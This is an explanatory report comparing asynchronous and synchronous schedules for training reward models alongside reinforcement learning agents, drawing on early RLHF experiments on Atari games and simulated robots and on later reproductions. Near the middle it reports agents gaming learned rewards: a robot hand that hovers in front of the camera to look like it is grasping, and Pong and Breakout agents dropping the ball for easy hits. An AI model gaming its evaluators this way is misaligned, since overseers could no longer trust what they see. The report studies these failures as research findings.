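# Asynchronous and synchronous training of reward models alongside reinforcement learning agents

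## What is trained alongside what, and what does "asynchronous" mean here?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system towards a goal that people can recognise but cannot easily write down. People compare samples of the system's behaviour and pick the one they prefer. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices, and the system then trains on these predictions because they are cheaper to obtain than new human judgments. Researchers first got this to work with large neural networks in 2017, on Atari games and simulated robots. The release of ChatGPT made RLHF famous, and it is now one of several stages in training chatbots.

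An RLHF system trains two models, a reward model and an agent. The reward model learns from examples of the agent's current behavior, and the agent learns from the reward model's scores. They can train at the same time or take turns, or the reward model can finish training before the agent starts. This report is about that choice of timing.

### The agent and its reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error in an environment, such as a video game or a physics simulator. At each environment step, the agent receives the current state, takes an action, and gets back a new state and a number called the reward. The policy is the rule that picks the actions, nowadays a neural network. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with a thermostat. The state is the room temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and the reward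 is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first the policy turns the heater on and off at random. After many rounds, it turns the heater on when the room is cold, because that has brought more reward. The agent is trained to maximize the return, which is the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards counting a little less.

Unlike the thermostat's reward, a reward for scrambling an egg does not fit in one line of code. Having a person score every step instead would take too long. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained their Atari agents for 50 million steps. At one second per step, a person would need about 19 months without sleep to score them all. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) add that the agent would sit idle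 while it waited for each score, and that people find it hard to give consistent numbers.

Comparisons are easier. In the 2017 experiments, a person watched two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and said which was better. Each answer took three to five seconds on average. People had to judge less than 1% of the agent's behaviour, while the reward model supplied the rewards for all of the agent's behaviour.

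### Turning comparisons into a reward

The reward model takes in what the agent observed at one step (in some versions also the action) and outputs a number. It learns only from preference labels, without being given the correct number for any step. Each label records that a person preferred segment A to segment B, preferred B to A, or called it a tie. If the person cannot compare the two, the pair is discarded.

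To connect the numbers to the labels, researchers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. Add up the predicted rewards of all the steps in segment A and call the sum R(A). Do the same for B. The model then assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

Suppose the sums are 2 and 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39, exp(1) is about 2.72, and 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) is about 0.73. The reward model in effect predicts a 73% chance that a person will pick A.

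Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(R(A)) gives 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A))), so only the difference between the sums matters. Sums of 102 and 101 also give 0.73. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, in that the gap between two ratings corresponds to a chance of winning and the zero point is arbitrary. Because the comparisons don't determine the zero point, Christiano and colleagues normalized the predicted rewards to a mean of zero and a fixed standard deviation before the agent trained on them.

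Training the reward model means adjusting its weights until its predictions fit the labels. The measure of misfit is the cross-entropy loss. For one comparison it is

loss = − [ μ(A) × log P(A preferred to B) + μ(B) × log P(B preferred to A) ]

where μ records the person's answer: μ(A) = 1 and μ(B) = 0 if they chose A, the reverse if they chose B, and one half each for a tie. In the example, a person who chose A produces a loss of −log 0.73, or about 0.31. A person who chose B produces −log 0.27, about 1.31. The size of the correction follows the size of the surprise. Differentiate the loss with respect to R(A) and the result has magnitude 0.27 when the person chose A and 0.73 when they chose B, so the unexpected label moves the sums almost three times as hard.

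Because R(A) is a plain sum, that correction applies equally to the predicted reward of every step in the clip, including steps that had nothing to do with the person's choice. A single label therefore doesn't show which moment mattered, but many labels together do. In Pong, for example, frames where the agent misses the ball repeatedly appear in the losing clip, while frames where nothing happens appear in both winning and losing clips, so their corrections roughly cancel. The reward model can therefore learn a reward for each step from labels on clips a second or two long.

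People also misclick. Under the unadjusted formula, a label that contradicts a gap of 10 between the sums has a probability close to zero and a loss of about 10, so a single misclick can change the reward model a lot. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) gives the adjusted probability as 0.9 × P + 0.05. This is never below 0.05, so the loss from a misclick is at most about 3.

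The same mathematics applies to language models, with a prompt as the state and a complete answer as the action. One prompt and one answer make up an episode, and R(A) is the reward model's single score for the whole answer instead of a sum over steps. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had people pick the best of four answers, so their version of the formula has four exponentials in the denominator instead of the pairwise version's two.

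### Three jobs and what passes between them

Christiano and colleagues split the work into three processes, and the split fits the later systems too:

1. Running and training the policy. The agent acts in the environment, the reward model scores each step, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy to earn more predicted reward.
2. Collecting labels. Software picks pairs of segments from the agent's recent behaviour and shows them to a person.
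3. Training the reward model. Supervised learning fits the reward model to the comparisons gathered so far.

Labellers label recordings of the policy's behaviour, the reward model trains on those labels, and the policy trains on the updated reward model's scores. Timing matters because of this loop. As the policy improves, the agent gets into situations that no labelled clip contains, and the reward model's scores there are extrapolations. If labels on the new behaviour arrive in time, they correct those scores.

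The jobs also run at very different speeds, so the designer of such a system has to decide which ones wait for the others. The 2017 Atari runs covered their 50 million steps in about a day, or nearly 600 steps a second. A contractor spent about four seconds on each comparison, and in that time the agent took more than 2,000 steps.

In asynchronous training, label collection, reward model learning and policy learning run as separate processes, each using the newest inputs it has without waiting for the others. The policy trains with the latest reward model it has received, and the reward model trains on whatever labels have come in. The reward for a given situation can therefore change between one policy update and the next.

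In synchronous training, the jobs take turns. The policy trains for a set number of steps against a fixed reward model. Then people label clips from those steps, the reward model trains on the enlarged set of labels, and the policy trains again. Ibarz and colleagues held the reward model fixed for 100,000 agent steps at a time.

Periodic batch updating is a looser variant in which the reward model is updated less often but more substantially. Ziegler and colleagues retrained their reward model from scratch 19 times over a run of two million episodes. Labelling continued in the background, and policy training paused only if the labels fell behind schedule. Labelling in such a system is nearly asynchronous, but the reward model still changes in discrete jumps, so the categories are not sharply separated.

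With a frozen reward model, people label samples once, usually from the starting policy. The reward model trains once on those labels, and the policy then trains against the unchanged reward model to the end. Ziegler and colleagues call this "offline" data collection. Other authors use "offline" for methods that train a language model directly on a fixed set of answers, with no new samples, so "frozen" is less ambiguous.

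None of these timings changes the formula, the loss or the direction in which data flows. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for this kind of learning, presents the 2017 method as strictly alternating between agent learning and reward learning, although the original ran them side by side. Its description of the method is otherwise fair. Anyone comparing results from a reimplementation with the original should know which schedule produced them.

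### Three meanings of "asynchronous"

The word "asynchronous" causes confusion because reinforcement learning researchers apply it to three different pairs of things. Here it refers to the reward model and the policy.

An older use of "asynchronous" concerns several copies of the agent. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2016) introduced A3C, short for asynchronous advantage actor-critic. The algorithm trains a policy (the actor) together with an estimate of how much reward to expect from each state (the critic). Many workers play at once, each in its own copy of the game. Each worker computes corrections to one shared set of weights and applies them without waiting for the others. Parallel play speeds up training and makes the data more varied, because frames from 16 games in progress differ more than consecutive frames from one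 game. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, still introduces A3C as a parallel implementation of advantage actor-critic. A3C involves no reward model, since the game supplies the score.

A2C is the synchronous form of A3C, in which the workers wait for one another and contribute to one joint update. Christiano and colleagues used A2C for Atari, so their agent was synchronous in the A3C sense, while their reward model trained asynchronously from it. Both details are in the same appendix. "Asynchronous" described the reward model, but it could easily be taken to mean the game-playing workers because Ibarz and colleagues later referred to the 2017 agent as A3C.

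The most recent use of "asynchronous" comes from language models, where writing answers takes up much of the computing time. Text generation and policy updates run asynchronously, with one group of processors writing answers using a slightly old copy of the policy while another group trains the newest copy. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this "increasingly central" to scaling up the training of language models, and most current work with "asynchronous RL" in its title is about it. The reward model can be frozen throughout, as it was in the experiments of Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024). In *Asynchronous RLHF*, they wrote that published RLHF work was, to their knowledge, "always synchronous", but they were referring to generation and policy updates. Some published RLHF work had trained reward models asynchronously seven years earlier.

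The two kinds of asynchrony also cause different kinds of staleness. When the reward model is trained asynchronously with the policy, its scores can be based on human labels of an earlier policy's behaviour (reward staleness). When generation runs asynchronously with policy updates, the training samples can come from a policy several updates old (policy staleness). A system can have either problem without the other.

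### On-policy and off-policy learning

How much harm old samples do depends on the learning algorithm. An on-policy algorithm learns only from samples that the current policy has just produced, and discards them after use. Examples are A2C and PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the latter long the standard choice for RLHF on language models. An off-policy algorithm can also learn from samples that older policies produced. It typically keeps them in a replay buffer, a large store of past steps, and reuses each one many times. DQN, the deep Q-network known for its Atari results, works this way. Kaufmann and colleagues note that on-policy training tends to be more stable but to get less out of each sample than off-policy training.

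On-policy methods have this restriction because their updates average over sampled actions. A policy-gradient method such as A2C samples actions and makes the ones that turn out well more probable. Its update is right on average only if actions appear in the data as often as the current policy would choose them. Suppose an older policy took some action half the time and the current one takes it a tenth of the time. The old data then contain that action five times too often, and the learner has to multiply its contribution by 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. Such importance weights work well while the two policies are close. When the policies differ too much, a few samples get enormous weights and dominate the update. Huang and colleagues diagnosed this failure in language-model training.

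Q-learning, the method behind DQN, avoids the problem by instead estimating the value of taking a given action in a given state. Its target is the reward for that step plus the discounted value of the best action available in the next state. That target doesn't depend on which policy chose the action, so the agent can still learn from old steps.

In practice, training is asynchronous to varying degrees. Noukhovitch and colleagues had a language model write N batches of answers before updating it on them one batch at a time. Training is on-policy when N = 1, but with N = 64 the last batch is 63 updates old when the model trains on it. Lambert points out that language model training can't be exactly on-policy anyway, because the software that generates text and the software that trains the model assign slightly different probabilities to the same words even when the weights are identical.

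Unlike the score in an ordinary game, a learned reward changes as the reward model trains, so a step stored in a replay buffer an hour ago may carry a reward from an earlier version of the model. Ibarz and colleagues stored steps without rewards and computed the reward each time the agent drew a step from the buffer. PEBBLE, an off-policy method that Lee and colleagues include in their benchmark, recomputes the rewards of all stored experience whenever the reward model changes, which is known as relabelling. Christiano and colleagues had no buffer of agent experience to correct. They preferred policy-gradient methods because they expected these to cope better with a changing reward, and accepted that the agent would need a great deal of fresh play.

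## How did the first asynchronous system work?

In the 2017 system, the agent and the reward model trained while people labelled the agent's behaviour. In Pong, for example, the agent plays 16 copies of the game in parallel, and its policy updates after every five steps in each copy. Software cuts the recorded play into clips of 25 steps, about 1.7 seconds, and shows a pair of them to a contractor. The contractor presses the left or right arrow key for the better clip, up for a tie, or down for "can't tell". The answer goes into a database that the reward model trains on, and the agent uses the reward model's latest weights to score its next steps.

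The policy updates more than 25 times while a contractor makes a single comparison. This probably matters little, since 25 small updates barely change how an Atari agent plays. A gap of several hours with no contractor working would matter more.

The contractors sometimes had to wait for the system, too. Christiano and colleagues warned them that the server might run out of clips and told them to wait a minute and refresh the page if it did.

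### Before the agent starts

An agent that never waits for its reward model needs a usable one from the first step. A new reward model has random weights and outputs arbitrary numbers, so an agent that trains on them learns arbitrary behavior. Christiano and colleagues worried about "irreversibly learning a bad policy based on an untrained predictor". They don't explain why the damage might be permanent, but a likely reason is that a policy stuck in one habit produces only clips of that habit, so people never see anything better to prefer.

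The first comparisons used clips from a policy with random weights. For each Atari game, the reward model trained on 500 of these comparisons for 200 epochs (passes through the data) before the agent began to learn. In the robotics tasks, 175 of the 700 comparisons, or a quarter, used such clips.

OpenAI later released a public version of the system, *rl-teacher*, which starts up synchronously. The agent acts at random until it has produced enough clips, and then the program waits until a person has labelled all 175 pairs. The reward model trains on those labels to convergence before the agent starts learning. From then on, the program requests another label every few seconds while the agent learns.

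Pretraining the reward model is also useful when it and the agent take turns training. The software library *imitation* (Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues, 2022) includes the 2017 algorithm rewritten to alternate in this way. By default, its *preference comparisons* module still trains the reward model for 200 times as many epochs in the first round as in later ones. An alternating program can train the reward model first in every round, whereas the asynchronous system needs a special phase in which the agent does not train.

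### Keeping new labels from getting lost

Once the agent is learning, the reward model trains continuously while new labels arrive slowly. The newest labels cover the agent's current behavior, but after 5,500 labels, the latest hundred make up less than 2% of the total.

For Atari, Christiano and colleagues kept only the last 3,000 labels in a buffer and trained the reward model on it continuously. The latest hundred labels made up 3.3% of a full buffer, and after 3,500 labels had come in, none of the 500 comparisons from the random policy remained. The reward model processed about one label for every ten agent steps, so it went through a full buffer in around 30,000 steps. That took less than a minute at the speed of those runs, and getting a label from a person took longer.

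The drawback is that the reward model stops training on the agent's old mistakes. If the agent returns to behaviour it last showed thousands of labels ago, the buffer may no longer hold the comparisons that would mark that behaviour as bad. Whether this happened in practice is unknown, because none of the published experiments varied the buffer's size.

A reward model that loops over the same few thousand labels for a whole day can also memorize them. To limit this, Christiano and colleagues held back part of the data from each reward model and adjusted a penalty on large weights to keep the loss on the held-back labels between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the training labels. In the Atari reward model they also used dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each training step so that the network can't rely too heavily on any one feature.

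### A steady scale for the reward

Besides the arbitrary zero point, a second reason to normalize the reward is that the reward model is still training. Suppose that clip A leads clip B by 1 in summed reward, which corresponds to a 73% chance that a person picks A. As more labels confirm that clips like A are better, the gap grows to 2, which corresponds to an 88% chance. The ranking of the clips hasn't changed, but the difference in raw reward has doubled, so an agent with a fixed learning rate would make larger updates for no good reason.

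Normalizing the reward removes this drift. Christiano and colleagues scaled the reward to a standard deviation of 1 in the robotics tasks and 0.05 in Atari. They chose 0.05 so they could reuse the learning rate and other settings that already worked with the real game score.

### Three reward models and the choice of clips

The reward model was an ensemble of three networks. Each network trained on its own random sample of the labels, drawn with replacement, so some labels appeared several times and others not at all. The software normalized each network's outputs separately so that the network with the largest outputs wouldn't dominate, then averaged the three to get the reward.

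The software also used the ensemble to choose which clips to show people. It drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, had each of the three networks predict the winner of each pair, and sent people the pairs on which the predictions varied most. This selects for disagreement between the networks rather than uncertainty within each one. Suppose the networks put the chance that clip A wins at 90%, 60% and 20%. At least two of these predictions must be substantially wrong, and a label will help correct them. If all three predictions are 50%, the variance is zero and the software passes over the pair, even though each network rates the two clips as equally likely to win.

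This way of choosing pairs helped less than one would expect, although the idea is sensible. Christiano and colleagues compared it with choosing pairs at random and found that it made performance worse in some tasks. They called it "a crude approximation" to asking the question whose answer would be most useful.

Choosing pairs by disagreement has the weakest evidence behind it of any part of the 2017 system, and later results are also mixed. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, a 2026 paper, tested disagreement-based selection on 12 standard tasks with synthetic labels. For one of the methods compared, it did worse on aggregate than random selection because it did very badly on two of the tasks.

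### Eight simulated robots

Christiano and colleagues tested the system on tasks that already had a reward function, which they hid from the agent and used to measure its performance. They compared training with labels from people, with synthetic labels from a program that always picks the clip with the higher true reward, and with the true reward itself, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

An agent can also pick up hints about its goal without any labels, for instance from episodes that end whenever the robot falls over. Christiano and colleagues removed such endings, and in the Atari games they covered the score with a black box.

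The first eight tasks involved simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Five were about moving a robot, which could be a one-legged hopper, a walker, a swimmer, a "cheetah" or a four-legged "ant". The other three were reaching for a target, balancing a pendulum and balancing a double pendulum. People supplied 700 labels per task. Contractors did most of the labelling, but one of the researchers labelled the reaching and cheetah tasks because time was short.

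With 700 labels, the agents came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight tasks. With 1,400 synthetic labels, they did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. A learned reward can be easier to learn from than the real one because the reward model tends to give credit to whatever usually comes before success, so the agent is rewarded earlier. However, training on the learned reward was less stable and varied more between runs.

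Depending on the task, human labels ranged from half as useful as synthetic ones to equally useful, except on Ant, where they were clearly more useful. Contractors had been told to prioritize standing upright, and this trained the robot better than the bonus for staying upright in the original reward.

These comparisons are only suggestive. Each synthetic curve is an average of five runs, but each human curve is a single run, in which a deep reinforcement learning agent can do unusually well or badly by chance.

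### Seven Atari games

The Atari games were harder. Contractors played each game for five minutes to learn it, then together gave 5,500 labels per game. The results with synthetic labels are averages of three runs, but those with human labels again come from only one run per game.

On BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 synthetic labels were enough to match or nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning. On Seaquest and Qbert, agents with synthetic labels eventually came close but took longer. On SpaceInvaders and Breakout, they never matched ordinary reinforcement learning, but they improved a lot, often clearing the first level of SpaceInvaders and scoring 20 in Breakout, or 50 with enough labels. Human error can't explain the shortfall on these two games, because the synthetic labels contain none.

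On the Atari game Qbert, the agent did well with synthetic labels but never got past the first level with human labels. Christiano and colleagues suspected that short clips of Qbert are confusing to watch. Leike, Martic and Legg wrote in *Learning through human feedback* (2017) that the system "failed to work at all" in games like Qbert and Breakout. That is fair for Qbert with human labels but seems too harsh for Breakout.

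Training on human labels worked better than training on the true score in Enduro, a racing game in which the player has to overtake other cars. An agent that steers at random hardly ever passes one, so the game gives it almost no reward to learn from. People preferred clips in which the agent made any progress towards passing a car, so it could learn from that progress.

On most of the other games, human labels did about as well as synthetic ones or slightly worse. Often 5,500 human labels worked about as well as 3,300 synthetic ones. Christiano and colleagues offered three possible explanations for the gap: people make mistakes, contractors on the same run disagree, and contractors label at an uneven rate. They didn't measure how much each contributed.

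Labelling rates are uneven because asynchronous training doesn't wait for labels. Contractors signed up for time slots in a spreadsheet, and for Atari they could start half an hour early or late. The agent took about a million steps in half an hour. A synchronous system would wait for a late contractor, making the run longer, but this one kept training with hardly any new labels. When the contractor did start, the labels were concentrated on whatever the agent was doing at that point. The same problem affected one of the robotics runs, where the Hopper agent improved irregularly because a contractor had deviated from the usual labelling schedule.

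### Backflips

Christiano and colleagues also taught agents behaviours that had no ready-made reward function, doing the labelling themselves. In the best-known example, the one-legged Hopper robot learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour.

According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the policy gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience in the background during this time. At 1.5 seconds a clip, 900 pairs of clips total 45 minutes of footage, or about 1% of those 70 hours. For comparison, the researchers spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand. It worked, but they found the result "a lot less elegant".

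The Half-Cheetah robot also learned from 800 comparisons to move forward on one leg. An Enduro agent learned from about 1,300 comparisons to stay level with other cars instead of passing them, though changes in the background scenery confused it. These behaviours have no true rewards, so the evidence for them is videos.

Fresh labels only help if they are correct. In another experiment, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the camera and the object instead. On screen this looked like grasping, and it fooled the evaluators. More labels of the same kind would have made the problem worse by rewarding the hovering. OpenAI solved it by adding thick lines to the scene so that people could judge depth.

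### Building it from separate processes

The 2017 paper describes the three processes in a few sentences. Matthew Rahtz rebuilt the system from that description as a side project and published the code. In 2020, Cody Wild did most of the refactoring of that code for the Center for Human-Compatible AI at UC Berkeley. The refactored version shows how the connections between the processes are implemented in software.

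The main program runs the agent and starts two subprocesses, one to collect labels and one to train the reward model. They communicate through queues, which hold data until the receiving process picks it up. The two queues follow opposite rules:

- Clips are cheap, and the agent should never have to stop. The queue for clips is small, and when it is full, the program throws new clips away. Between one question and the next, the labelling process spends half a second picking up as many clips as it can.
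- Labels are expensive, so the program never throws one away. The labelling process waits until it has put the label on the queue. In the reward model's process, a background thread does nothing but receive labels and store them, so that they come in even in the middle of training.

An asynchronous system still makes a person wait for a fraction of a second, but it doesn't hold up the agent.

Wild packaged all of this as an environment wrapper, a layer of software between the game and the agent. The wrapper passes each frame from the game to the agent but replaces the game's reward with the reward model's. The learning algorithm needs no changes because the wrapper has the same interface as an ordinary game. A user can also switch off label collection and reward training and load an already trained reward model, which then stays frozen.

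The reproduction also suggests which parts of the original are dispensable. Rahtz asked for labels at a constant rate instead of a declining one, used a single reward model instead of three, picked clips at random, and left out the penalty on large weights. The system still learned Pong, Enduro and a toy task with a moving dot. These tasks are easy compared with the full set from 2017, so the missing parts may well matter on other tasks.

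### Why it was hard to debug

*Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (Rahtz, 2018) reports that the project took about eight months instead of the expected three and cost around $850 in cloud computing. Getting the code to work on even the simple toy task took four times as long as writing the first implementation.

The worst bug came from the split between processes. Game frames went into two training loops, one for the policy and one for the reward model, and Rahtz had forgotten to normalize them in the second. Training runs kept failing, and Rahtz took a couple of months to find out why. The obvious metric, how often the reward model predicted the right label, looked fine. The fault showed only in the rewards themselves, which Rahtz didn't examine closely until much later.

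A second bug involved dropout. The reward model processes both clips of a pair with the same network, so dropout should switch off the same parts for both, but Rahtz found that it didn't. Fixing this broke training completely, even though the reward model's accuracy stayed exactly the same. In both cases, accuracy on comparisons was a poor guide to whether an agent could learn from the reward.

Another bug, caused by multithreading, went unnoticed for several months. The number of frames per second fell slowly over each run, which Rahtz attributed to a harmless inefficiency. Rahtz recommends measuring how fast every queue empties and every database grows, because a fault in one process often first appears as an unusual measurement in another.

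Some of the trouble would have come up in any deep reinforcement learning project. A Pong run took up to ten hours, so testing an idea could take a day. Near the end, Rahtz repeated a previously successful run of the toy task three times with the same settings, and only one succeeded. This variation makes it hard to tell whether a run failed because of a bug or by chance. Rahtz advises anyone choosing a paper to reproduce to look for one with few components.

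The software consultancy AE Studio dropped the asynchronous design for a different reason. It wanted a version that one person could run alone, according to its post *DIY RLHF*. In the 2017 design, the reward model and the agent would keep training while that person took a break and could overfit to old labels. AE Studio's version pauses training until the person comes back.

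## How does a synchronous loop do the same job?

Ibarz and colleagues, a team from DeepMind and OpenAI that included three of the 2017 researchers, built a synchronous loop for Atari games.

### One turn of the loop

A run has 500 iterations of 100,000 agent steps each. That makes 50 million steps, as many as in the 2017 Atari runs. Each iteration has four parts:

1. The agent plays and learns for 100,000 steps while the reward model stays fixed.
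2. Software picks random clips of 25 steps from the play it has just recorded and puts them in pairs.
3. An annotator labels the pairs, and the labels go into a buffer.
4. The reward model trains on 6,250 batches of 16 pairs, drawn at random from the buffer.

In the last part of each iteration, the reward model trains on 100,000 pairs, counting repeats, although an average iteration adds only about 13 new labels. Unlike the 3,000-label buffer of 2017, this buffer never drops a label, and it holds 6,800 by the end. Even then, each label is used more than a dozen times on average in one round of training. New labels therefore influence the reward model before the agent takes another step. In the asynchronous system, the agent keeps learning from the reward model's older weights while the reward model trains on a new label.

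The scale of the reward also stays fixed during an iteration, because the software normalizes the reward only once every 100,000 steps. The agent therefore learns from the same reward function for the whole iteration, and then the function changes all at once.

Ibarz and colleagues used a single reward model instead of three. They found that choosing clips by disagreement between several networks was no better than choosing at random, and that it slowed the reward model's updates. Slow updates are a bigger problem in a synchronous loop, where the agent has to wait for them.

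### Before the first turn

The loop also needs a reward model to start with. The preparation here is more elaborate than in 2017, because in most of the experiments the agent received demonstrations, which were three to nine episodes per game recorded by an expert game tester. In games such as Montezuma's Revenge, an agent that explores at random almost never finds a reward, so people have nothing useful to compare.

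The agent first learns to imitate the expert by training on 20,000 batches of demonstration data. It then plays, and an annotator labels 500 pairs of clips from that play. The reward model trains on these labels for 50,000 batches. Finally, the agent trains on the demonstrations again for 60,000 batches. It needs this second pass because part of its learning rule uses a reward for every demonstrated step, and during the first pass the untrained reward model outputs only small random numbers.

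Some runs added 1,000 labels that took no human time. Software paired clips of the agent's early play with clips of the expert and marked the expert's as better. These labels helped in the three games where exploration is hardest but hurt in Breakout, where the expert played badly.

### When people did the labelling

Most of the experiments used synthetic labels. These arrived immediately after each iteration, so the loop was strictly synchronous.

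With human annotators, the reward model and the agent still took turns, but the labelling followed a separate schedule. People labelled clips about every six hours, or once every 12 iterations, and the agent took about 1.2 million steps between batches of labels. Under the published protocol, the reward model still trained after each iteration, but most of the time it had no new labels to train on.

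A likely reason is the labeler's schedule. At twelve iterations every six hours, each iteration takes half an hour and a full run takes about ten days. Ibarz and colleagues assumed that a person labels 750 pairs an hour, so 13 pairs take about a minute. A strictly synchronous loop would have needed someone to label for one minute every half hour, day and night, for ten days. With a delivery every six hours, the average session is about 12 minutes.

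The 2017 agent played roughly ten times faster than the one here, so a contractor who started half an hour late in 2017 left a gap of about as many agent steps as a six-hour gap here.

The gap also complicates the comparison between human and synthetic labels. Human labels worked better than synthetic ones on BeamRider, about as well on most other games, and clearly worse on Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Ibarz and colleagues attribute the worse results to the labels themselves. In Pong and Breakout, annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could gain by dropping the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, annotators penalized deaths, which don't lower the game's score, and the agent became passive. Annotators also mislabeled 5 to 10% of comparisons, but when the researchers simulated mistakes at those rates, performance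 fell substantially only on Montezuma's Revenge.

These explanations are convincing, since the learned rewards for those three games visibly failed to match the true ones. But human labels arrived a twelfth as often as synthetic ones, and the researchers didn't test synthetic labels on the six-hour schedule, so some of the damage could have come from the delay.

### How well it worked

With demonstrations, synthetic labels and the automatic extra labels, the loop outscored the same learning algorithm trained on the true game score in Pong (19 against 11) and Private Eye (52,000 against 42,500), but did worse in the other seven games. The gap was small in BeamRider (4,100 against 5,170) and very large in Seaquest (500 against 12,400).

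In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that has to surface for air, and the agent failed because it never learned to do so. Ibarz and colleagues had hidden the ends of episodes from the agent and replaced them with a small penalty, which was less than the agent gained by staying down and shooting. The failure therefore had little to do with timing. The results are respectable overall, given that the labels covered less than 1% of the agent's steps.

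Ibarz and colleagues also compared their loop, without demonstrations, with the 2017 system.

| Game | 2018 loop (DQN), 6,800 labels | 2018 loop (DQN), 3,400 labels | 2017 system (A2C), 5,500 labels | 2017 system (A2C), 3,300 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 3,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Breakout | 100 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Enduro | 1,600 | 1,400 | 0 | 0 |
| Pong | 19 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
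| Qbert | 5,800 | 7,800 | 13,000 | 5,000 |
| Seaquest | 1,000 | 800 | 1,200 | 800 |

The closest match between synchronous and asynchronous training is in the columns with 3,400 and 3,300 labels. There the synchronous loop does better on Breakout, Enduro and Qbert, worse on BeamRider, and about the same on Pong and Seaquest. These differences may not come only from whether training was synchronous.

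But the learning algorithm also changed, and that alone can produce gaps of this size. Mnih and colleagues compared algorithms using the true game scores, without a reward model. On Enduro, all their versions of A3C, the asynchronous form of A2C, scored about −82, while DQN scored 476 and three improved versions of DQN scored between 1,217 and 2,077. The 2018 agent combined all three improvements. The 2017 system therefore probably scored zero on Enduro because its agent couldn't learn to overtake, regardless of when its reward model was trained.

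The algorithm doesn't explain every result, though. On Breakout, Mnih and colleagues found A3C ahead, with 552 to 767 points against 304 to 412 for DQN and the same three variants. With learned rewards the order is reversed. The reversal could be due to the synchronous loop or to luck. Breakout scores depend heavily on whether the agent learns to tunnel through the wall and bounce the ball behind it, and Ibarz and colleagues describe their results on this game as especially noisy.

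Other scores in the table are noisy too. Doubling the labels lowered the synchronous loop's score on both BeamRider and Qbert. More labels should not make an agent worse, so differences of a few thousand points on these games mean little.

Besides the algorithm, the label counts differ, and the 2018 loop dropped the ensemble, chose clips at random, kept all its old labels and added random noise to the reward model's training images. These differences make it impossible to isolate the effect of timing from the table. Ibarz and colleagues concluded only that reward learning works with two very different learning algorithms. The table supports that conclusion and also shows that a synchronous loop can work.

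### A loop for one person

*ae rlhf*, AE Studio's single-user version of the 2017 system, is synchronous even with a human labeller. The user runs a script that records clips of an untrained agent, labels all the pairs in a web browser, and runs a second script that trains the reward model. A third script then alternates between training the agent and waiting for the user to label new clips. The user stops when the agent is good enough.

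Pausing training while the user is away prevents overfitting only during those breaks. No matter how attentive the user is, the agent still trains against the same reward model for a fixed number of iterations between sets of labels.

AE Studio first tried the loop on Cart Pole, a simple task in which a cart has to keep a pole upright. After one round of training, the agent balanced the pole but drifted to the left. After a second round it hardly drifted. Labelling and training together took less than half an hour.

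The Atari results were modest. In Donkey Kong, the agent learned to move right towards the first ladder and then got stuck. In Pong, it hit the ball in the lower half of the screen but lost the point whenever the ball came to the upper half. AE Studio thinks more training would probably have fixed this but didn't try, since the code was for teaching. Synchronous training probably didn't cause the problem in Pong, because Ibarz and colleagues' synchronous loop reached 19 points there, close to the maximum of 21.

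### The order of steps in *imitation*

In each round, the *imitation* library collects clips, gathers preferences, trains the reward model, and then trains the agent. Ibarz and colleagues (2018) start each iteration by training the agent, but they label clips and train the reward model once beforehand, so the cycle is the same. An *imitation* run ends by training the agent with the newest reward model, and nobody labels the agent's behavior in that last phase. The 2018 runs end with reward model training instead, so no agent in the run uses the final update.

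The library enforces the turns by raising an error if a program tries to train the agent again before collecting the clips from the previous round. When the library has more recorded play than it needs, it uses the most recent, because that comes from the version of the agent closest to the current one.

In *Learning a Reward Function using Preference Comparisons*, a tutorial for the imitation library, an agent learns to swing up a pendulum from 200 comparisons spread over six rounds. In the second round of the logged run, the program needs 10,200 steps of play to make 102 clips but has only 1,600 from finished episodes of the agent's training. It runs the current policy for another 8,600 steps without training it, with some of that play partly random for variety. Over the whole run, the agent takes at least 32,000 steps just to produce clips and about 12,000 to learn.

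An advantage of making clips this way is that most of them show the policy exactly as it is when its next round of training begins. The extra steps hardly matter in a simulator that takes little compute, but they would matter on a real robot.

The program reports 1,000 steps of agent training per round, but the log shows 2,048 because the learning algorithm collects that many before each update. The agent therefore gets about twice as much training as expected from the settings.

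By the end, the reward model predicts about 96% of its training comparisons correctly, while the agent's true score is still around −1,200, where it started. The tutorial's five iterations are deliberately too few for the agent to learn much, and the comments recommend 60 for better results.

Training the reward model and the agent in turn adds little delay in this library because training never has to wait for a person to give preferences. According to the library's documentation, synthetic preferences are "currently the only option", and adding human preferences is left for the future.

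### What each design asks of its builder

Synchronous runs are easier to repeat. In the 2018 loop, the settings alone determine which version of the reward model scores which step. In an asynchronous system, this also depends on the speed of the machine. Christiano and colleagues report their reward model's speed only for "our hardware", and a faster processor could have changed the training even with the same code. Results can still differ when the timing is identical, because reinforcement learning varies a lot from run to run.

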